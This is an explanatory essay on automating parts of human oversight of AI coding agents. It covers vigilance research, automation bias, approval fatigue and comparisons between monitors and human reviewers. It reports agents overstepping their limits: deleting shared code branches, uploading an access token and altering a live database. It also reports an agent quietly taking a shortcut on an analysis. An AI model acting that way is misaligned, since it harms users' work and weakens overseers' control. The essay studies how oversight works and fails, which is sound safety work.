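# Automating Part of Human Oversight While Keeping Overseers Able to Intervene

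## What overseers do and how automation changes the job

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does, judging whether something has gone wrong, and stopping or correcting it. Control-room operators do this for chemical plants, pilots for autopilots and radiologists for software that reads scans. Programmers now do it for AI agents, which are AI systems that can run commands, edit files and use other software on a person's behalf. The person responsible for this work is the overseer. People also scrutinise systems during design and after failures, but, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes, the term usually refers to people who oversee a system while it runs.

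Partial automation gives some oversight functions to an automated monitor, a program that checks another system's behaviour and allows, flags or blocks it, while people keep the rest. A program does not get bored, and it can read every line of a log. But handing over some functions also changes the job left to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it.

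### A running example

Suppose a company's coding agent proposes 1,000 consequential actions a day, such as shell commands, database changes, uploads, and deployments. Five of them are dangerous, and a small team must stop those five without delaying the other 995 for long.

The numbers are invented, but Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of real misbehaviour by its agents. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three entries: an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed all three to an overeager model taking initiative that the user had not intended.

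The base rate, the share of all cases that are real problems, is 0.5% here. A rate below 1% is plausible. In a sample of almost a million agent actions, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% looked irreversible. This is only a loose guide, because an AI model classified the actions and an irreversible action can be harmless (the paper counted an email to a customer as irreversible).

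An overseer or a monitor can make two kinds of mistake. A miss lets a real problem through, and a false alarm flags or blocks a harmless case. If five of a day's 1,000 actions are dangerous and a monitor flags 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, it has produced one miss and 16 false alarms. Passing a flagged case to a person for a decision is called escalation. At 30 seconds per case, a person would need more than eight hours to read all 1,000 actions and ten minutes to read the 20 flagged ones, but a person who reads only those 20 will never see the dangerous action the monitor missed.

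### The steps of oversight

In the example of the deleted branches, an overseer first has to select the command for inspection from the day's thousand. They then have to detect that something is wrong and diagnose it: the user asked for a tidy-up, probably of local copies, but the command will delete shared branches that may hold colleagues' work. Next, they decide whether to refuse, ask the user or let the command run. Finally, they act by blocking the command or, if it has already run, restoring what it deleted.

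*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the process in much the same way, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Its medical example shows that these steps recur at different scales. A radiologist spots a false positive, judges that it puts the patient at risk, overrides the software and changes the report. Over a longer period, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in such errors, a committee restricts the software to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected groups.

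Selection is the easiest of these steps to forget. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers. Nobody told the participants which answers needed checking, and many tried to check them all, which left under 15 seconds for each. Those who did found this ineffective and frustrating.

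Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The steps of oversight correspond fairly directly to these functions.

| Step of oversight | Function | What a program could do for the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Gathering information | Pass over file reads and other actions that change nothing |
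| Detecting | Analysing information | Flag a deletion that reaches shared code |
| Diagnosing | Analysing information | Compare the command with what the user asked for |
| Deciding | Choosing an action | Recommend refusal, or settle on it |
| Acting | Carrying out the action | Block the command |

A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so how much to automate must be decided separately for each one. A program might do nearly all the selecting and none of the deciding. Another might block obvious disasters on its own and leave every doubtful case to a person. In the model, the main test of any such choice is how it affects the workload, grasp of the situation, skill, and complacency of the people involved. Complacency here means checking automation too little because it has usually been right.

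### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

When a person intervenes matters as much as how functions are divided between person and machine. In the strictest arrangement, the overseer approves each action before it runs. Nothing irreversible then happens without a human decision, but the overseer has to make more decisions as the agent does more work. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its plans. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less carefully after receiving many of them.

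A high approval rate is weak evidence that overseers approve actions without checking them, since even a perfect overseer would approve 99.5% of actions in the running example. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code proposed to its users is more informative. It shows that users were capable of saying no, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

The overseer can instead let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. People seem to move towards this approach with experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets these trends as a change of strategy, with people still watching,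 and that may be right. But the figures don't show how often anyone interrupted a dangerous action in time. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another was that the agent was slow or stuck. Some actions, such as deletions, can finish before a person has read the command. As Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

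Reviewing work after the event removes the time pressure and can catch problems that a glance at the result would miss. At a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck the answer fell within tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the procedure. Such reviews can be laborious. A system of five cooperating agents generated 90 messages totalling 7,230 words when asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east.

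Review cannot prevent anything, so it suits edits to files under version control, where the team can restore an earlier copy, but does little for a leaked password. Most arrangements therefore combine the three and add limits that people set in advance, such as denying the agent access to the live database. Passi and Singh call setting these limits "steering."

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation affects the person left in charge. It is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed in order to eliminate human error, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

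Bainbridge starts with a designer who shares that view and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little thought given to supporting them. These tasks are of two kinds. The operator must monitor the automation and, if it fails, either call someone more experienced or take over. In a takeover, a person resumes direct control or decision-making.

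Bainbridge reports from earlier studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

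Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor of an automated plant "has been given an impossible task." The plant's owners installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator. If it applies fully specified rules faster than a person can, and to more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is applying them correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is hard to see why human judgement should be good enough to overrule it.

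Operators also lose practice when their work is automated. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall more easily what they use often and learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

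When something breaks, the case that reaches the operator is likely to be unusual, because the automation has been handling the ordinary ones, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore suggests, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

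This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and each of its steps is an empirical claim that may hold better in some jobs than in others. Strauch supports one step by citing a study by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automated one. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accept the ironies and criticize designers further. They argue that engineers treat human variability as a defect, even though people's ability to depart from procedure lets them handle situations that designers failed to foresee. An overseer is most useful in those situations, and a job that consists of clicking "approve" makes poor use of that ability.

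*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, and most of it still holds. The "impossible task" applies least well. Bainbridge had in mind a computer following fully specified rules, whereas a coding agent often goes wrong by misreading what its user wanted, which the user can still judge well. A coding agent is also easier to stop. An aircraft has to stay in the air while the crew thinks, but pausing a coding agent usually just delays the company's work, and Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down.

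The skill problem looks worse for people overseeing agents than for Bainbridge's operators, who had at least run the plant themselves in the past. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who learns a task with an agent may never acquire the expertise needed to oversee it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) names slow, largely invisible skill loss as a risk even where agents only assist.

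### Three ways an overseer can fail

Specialists call the combined result the out-of-the-loop problem, meaning that people who have been watching automation instead of doing the task intervene more slowly or less well. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop performance. By that standard the programmer who approves commands all day is already out of the loop, even though people use the phrase "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement with a person in it.

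Three failures cause the problem, and they need different remedies. Suppose the coding agent proposes a database change that will destroy customer records, and the overseer lets it through.

The overseer may not have looked, which is a failure of attention. Complacency and approval fatigue both lead to it. Automation bias, which is following a machine's advice or relying on the absence of a warning despite other available evidence, can also lead to it. For example, the overseer may not open a file because the monitor didn't flag it. Automation bias can also affect an overseer who looks carefully, sees the contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Fewer prompts, shorter shifts and better alarms help with failures of attention.

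An overseer may also read the command carefully and not know that it points at the live database, because the agent switched from the test copy twenty steps earlier. This overseer lacks situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge's operators were building it up in the half-hour before their shift. The overseer needs a display that shows which database is in use, or time to catch up before deciding, because being told to concentrate will not supply the missing information.

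In the third case, the overseer looked and knew the database was live, but could no longer work out what the command would do to it because they had not written one like it for two years. This is a failure of skill. Losing a skill because automation has replaced the practice is called deskilling, and only practice restores the skill.

The three look identical from outside because the record shows only an approval and some missing data. Telling them apart takes different checks. In a seeded test, someone inserts a known problem into the normal flow of work to see whether the overseer catches it, though this doesn't reveal why the overseer missed a problem. Stopping the work and asking the overseer what the agent is doing, and to which systems, tests situation awareness. To check skill, the team has to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well the person does the task without the automation.

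An overseer can be attentive, informed and skilled and still fail. For example, an engineer who spots the dangerous command but has no authority to block it cannot prevent the loss of the records. Faas and colleagues summarise an account by Sterz and others in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted person lacks) and the intention to do the job properly.

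Fixing one oversight problem can make another worse. A monitor that cuts a team's daily caseload from 1,000 to 20 reduces the strain on their attention. But the team no longer sees the other 980 ordinary actions, which showed them what the agent was working on and kept them in practice at judging it.

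## Measuring how much people catch before automating

Suppose a supplier offers the coding team a monitor that stops three of the five dangerous actions a day. The team should compare it with its current reviewers rather than with a perfect one. Switching to the monitor would triple the number of dangerous actions stopped if reviewers now stop one of the five, but would reduce it if they stop four. The team therefore needs to know its current catch rate before it automates. It can't get that rate from its records, because a dangerous action that nobody noticed looks like any other approval until the damage is discovered. To measure the rate, the team has to give reviewers known problems and count how many they stop.

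Psychologists have run experiments of this sort since the 1940s. They have found that people catch less the longer they watch, and less when what they are looking for is rare.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines more often as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, as the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. In Mackworth's Clock Test, a pointer moved around a blank face one step per second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, a base rate of 1%, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

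Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many different tasks gave a similar curve. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, plots three early experiments in which people caught roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start and between half and three-quarters at the end.

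Telling people to concentrate is a weak remedy. In one version of the test, participants were told to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. In another, a telephone message after an hour urged them to try harder, and Shalev reports a sharp improvement. *The vigilance decrement* attributes this improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

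A fall in catches can come about in two ways. People may get worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence that a signal produces and the average evidence that a non-signal produces, in standard deviations. The usual estimate is

d′ = z(share of signals caught) − z(share of non-signals flagged),

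where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. Take a watcher who starts a shift catching 80% of signals with 5% false alarms, and ends it catching 60% with 1% false alarms. Catches have dropped by a quarter, but d′ has hardly moved (2.5 at the start, 2.6 at the end). This watcher can see the signals as well as before but reports fewer of them.

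Researchers still disagree about whether the vigilance decrement reflects a change in criterion or a loss of sensitivity. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed it to the criterion. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in most conditions, but in 2016 Thomson and colleagues replied that such losses can be an artefact of tasks where false alarms are so close to zero that they cannot fall further. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that the artefact is real but not that it explains every case. An auditor doesn't need to settle this, but does need to count false alarms as well as catches, because catches alone can't distinguish a team that has become reluctant to object from one that can no longer recognise a problem.

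These findings may not fully apply to a programmer reading permission prompts, because Mackworth's signal was gone in a second, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Donald Broadbent, a leading early researcher, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. In some experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, detection declined little or not at all even over several hours, though people still missed many signals. If programmers scrutinize prompts less as the day goes on, the cause is probably not a failure to see them.

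### Rare problems

Radiology researchers first raised the concern that people overlook what they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in the laboratory in 2005 and found that searchers missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later evidence of the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. When no more than a tenth of displays contain a target, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

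A breast screening study shows that a test can overstate how much people catch. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert readers look for the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. A hospital that tested its readers on a batch with many cancers would therefore have concluded that they caught 88%, when they caught 70% in the clinic. The coding team would make the same mistake if it tested its engineers on 20 commands, ten of them dangerous.

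Rarity also matters for each type of problem separately. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The coding team's base rate of 0.5% covers several different dangers. If a tenth of them are leaked passwords, an overseer sees one leak in every 2,000 actions. Reading a command is a different skill from visual search, so the percentages will not carry over. But the team's catch rate for its rarest problems could easily be much lower than its average.

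Some of these misses are hasty answers, and people catch many of them when an experimenter lets them correct their last response. Mind wandering may account for others. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially in the group that rarely saw a T. The rarity of the target added little to the predictions of statistical models that already included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that rarity has no effect of its own, because the better models were often only slightly better and two decades of other results suggest that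 it does have one.

The effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. Offices often respond to a missed problem by adding a second approver, and the failure of paired search in this study is a reason to measure whether that works before relying on it.

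### Approving an agent's commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a problem very close to the coding team's. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

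The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated monitor, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

At these rates, the coding team would face 25 dangerous actions in a five-day week. Its people would stop three or four of them, whereas the classifier would stop 22.

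Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six clearly dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the misses.

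The artificial setting could have distorted the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code, and a bad command would not have harmed them, which probably made them careless. But they knew that someone was assessing them, the command was clearly dangerous, and one of the 50 prompts in a session was bad, a base rate of 2%, four times that of the running example. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for engineers guarding their own database, although their rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's.

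Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The experiment also measured only one kind of error. It didn't count the harmless commands that either side refused, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The 3% rejection rate for single permission prompts means little on its own, but the experiment helps to interpret it, because most testers approved a prompt that they should have rejected. Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this result suggests that it may be easier to get careful attention for one substantial decision than for 50 small ones, though Anthropic did not test whether people notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

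Many users have stopped looking at prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules cover programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Manual approval catches nothing in those sessions, so a team that measures only the prompts people answer will overestimate its protection.

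Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every level of severity.

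This evidence comes from real work, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. People who switch to auto mode may do different work or describe what they want more carefully. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage there falls even if users are no safer. The comparison agrees with the experiment but would be weak evidence alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

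### Checking finished code

People reviewing finished work have more time than people approving commands, who decide in seconds. To study how reviewers use that time, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to produce six short functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and let them read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

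Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, so idleness was not the problem, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they only reran a supplied example, asked the agent to "check" its code, or did something similar. For example, one function added up a gym member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but the supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge might not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

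Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Both groups probably had similar grounds for confidence, since the code looked plausible and had passed a check. One participant explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." A participant who never thought of refunds would also have had no reason to doubt how the code handled them.

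People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator, at 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. These ratings were informative mainly relative to the same person's usual rating. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, but part of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable signal. Programming skill mattered, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

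The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The tasks were short, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. On the other hand, silent defects were common enough to make the test easier, appearing in a third of the tasks. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had fared, and one had begun to suspect a trap. A team that wants to know what its reviewers catch should therefore count the defects they find rather than ask how sure they are.

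### Working behind a reliable monitor

A catch rate measured before automation may not hold afterward. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the failures than people whose system varied in reliability. The researchers described this as the first direct evidence that complacency affects performance.

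This happened only when people also had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their sole task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. That suggests people were moving their attention to where it seemed more useful, which is sensible until the automation fails. A programmer who answers an agent's prompts in the middle of other work is therefore more at risk of missing failures. Giving the job to a dedicated reviewer might help, although that person would then have Mackworth's problem of a long watch with little to see. Making a monitor erratic on purpose would be a strange remedy, since the monitor would miss more in order to keep people attentive.

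Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the same thing with coding agents. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but the result suggests that a single success may be enough to restore trust.

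Another problem is that people may miss the same commands as the monitor. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 17 if they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. A human check on everything the classifier allowed would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even that may be optimistic, since these testers were not working behind the classifier and had not seen the successes that could make them complacent.

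### Remedies for inattention

Giving people the task back for a while can counter complacency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine gauges. The experimenters temporarily returned the engine task to manual control. For one group they followed a model set in advance, and for another they based the decision on how well the person had been monitoring. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation.

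The coding team could do something similar by having an engineer make some of the database changes by hand for part of a morning. This would take less human time than abandoning the automation, and it might restore some of the context that filtering removes. But an agent's work covers many systems, so it is harder to hand back whole than a flight task, and an hour of database changes may not make the engineer any better at noticing leaked passwords.

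Breaks are the longest-studied remedy for declining vigilance. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour rest after the first half-hour restored performance completely. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which much shorter breaks, 30 seconds every five minutes, greatly reduced the decline.

Rotation is less certain to help, because its effect depends on the task people rotate to. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, gave 266 students the demanding task of spotting ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of a screen. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for just under two minutes, another switched to watching for a particular letter, and the third carried on. All three then returned to the ovals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the group that rested improved from 0.915 to 0.931. The group that switched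 fell from 0.910 to 0.886, about as much as the group that carried on (0.908 to 0.883). Switching did help with speed, as responses slowed by 33 milliseconds in that group, compared with 70 in the group that carried on and 18 in the group that rested.

These are small differences on a task lasting only minutes, and *The vigilance decrement* warns that the scale Helton and Russell used can show a decline when people have only become more reluctant to respond. But in a second experiment, with 521 students, rest again came out best and uninterrupted work worst. Moving someone from approving one agent's commands to reading another agent's logs is therefore likely to give them less relief than the schedule suggests. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes a survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue, and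 suggests keeping part of the working day free of oversight. Hallsworth also points out that an overseer can be both overloaded and bored on the same day, and that the two problems need almost opposite responses.

Breaks can at best return people to the catch rate they started with. In Anthropic's experiment that rate was about 17%, and at that rate the coding team would still stop fewer than one of its five dangerous actions a day.

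## Choosing which parts of oversight to automate

A team whose reviewers catch so little has good reason to automate some of their work, but it still has to choose which parts. For example, a monitor could highlight the command that deletes shared branches of code, putting it at the top of the reviewer's queue with the branch names in red. It could also diagnose the problem by explaining how the command goes beyond what the user asked for. It could then recommend refusal, or refuse the command on its own and leave a note.

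Each version leaves the reviewer less to work out than the one before. If a command is only highlighted, the reviewer still has to understand what it does. With a diagnosis, they only have to judge whether the explanation is right, which is quicker but easier to skip. With a recommendation, they look for a reason to disagree, and with an automatic refusal, they have nothing to do unless somebody complains.

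The effect of a monitor's mistake also depends on which part of oversight is automated. If the monitor only highlights commands, one that it misses looks like the other 995 unhighlighted commands, and a reviewer with time to spare might still notice it. If the monitor also diagnoses commands, wrongly labeling one "routine clean-up" makes the reviewer less likely to notice the problem. If the monitor makes the decision, its mistake takes effect immediately.

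Highlighting seems to fit how people like to work. Participants who oversaw an AI grader in a study by Faas and colleagues were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses than about checking every answer. It is harder to automate diagnosis without also automating the decision. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers of AI decision aids often automate the human's decision unintentionally, which turns the person into a passive supervisor. A monitor that shows "high risk, refuse" in large type and hides its evidence behind a link would have this effect, even if the company's policy describes it as advice.

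### What people lose when a machine decides

Much of the later advice on this choice goes back to an experiment reported in Endsley and Kiris's *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Students made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules modelled on a specialist's knowledge. Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision-making the program did.

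| Level of control | The expert system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Did nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Decided and acted |
| Consent | Chose an option and acted if the person agreed | Agreed or refused |
| Veto | Chose an option and acted unless the person objected | Objected if necessary |
| Full automation | Chose an option and acted | Watched |

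The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had been watching full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand throughout, and the three intermediate groups fell in between.

Endsley and Kiris measured situation awareness by asking participants questions about the situation they were in. Some questions tested whether participants had taken in the basic facts, and others tested whether they understood what those facts meant for the task. The groups did about equally well on the facts, but understanding was worse under automation, and worst under full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route does not need to put the facts together the way they would if they were choosing it themselves.

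This means the coding team needs more than a reviewer watching the screen. The permission prompt also falls at the consent level, since the agent chooses the command and the user agrees or refuses. But the harm Endsley and Kiris measured was slower decisions by novices on a simple task. Such a delay could be serious for a pilot but trivial for a programmer who can pause the agent.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots' monitoring responses were faster than under full automation when the machine found and identified targets but the pilot kept the final decision.

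Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, report results that complicate the simple rule these findings suggest, which is to let the machine gather and analyse information and leave the decision to the person. They separated the functions in a dynamic control task and made the automation fail several times. People benefited most from having the computer carry out actions, but only while it worked, and those who no longer carried out actions themselves recovered worse from failures. Contrary to the rule, automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness. Performance suffered when the person and the computer generated options jointly, so sharing a function was not a safe compromise either.

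### The 2014 meta-analysis

Individual experiments had produced conflicting results, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a function, or also performed a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating two outcomes as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

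τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs.

It runs from −1, when every increase in automation comes with a lower value of the outcome, to +1, when every increase comes with a higher one. A negative figure therefore means that more automation tends to come with worse performance and situation awareness, but also with a lighter workload.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
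|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help during normal operation and to hurt after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The result in the first row is the best supported. The evidence on situation awareness is mixed, with five experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding an improvement. Because τ measures only order, a designer cannot use any of these figures to estimate how much worse people perform.

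The meta-analysis also proposed a boundary between automation that helps people analyse a situation and automation that helps them choose or carry out an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The explanation, which resembles Endsley's, is that choosing an action yourself builds the understanding you need when the automation stops. The researchers advised keeping people involved in decisions and actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. They did not find a safe amount of automation below that boundary, and the pooled results suggested that each increase has some drawback. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* recounts that researchers had hoped a medium degree would deliver the benefits while preserving awareness and skill.

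The −0.90 figure is based on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a failure, and the same three researchers (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) ran both. Endsley and Kaber's finding that automated selection improved awareness is also hard to reconcile with a boundary at that point. A designer can treat the boundary as a reasonable guess about where the risk rises, but should test it on their own system.

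### The dispute over professional operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four that used other participants, including air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of the three found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only the study of controllers measured performance after a failure, and it also found no effect of the degree of automation.

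Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off in a setting much closer to real work, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of support from a computerized procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed detectably.

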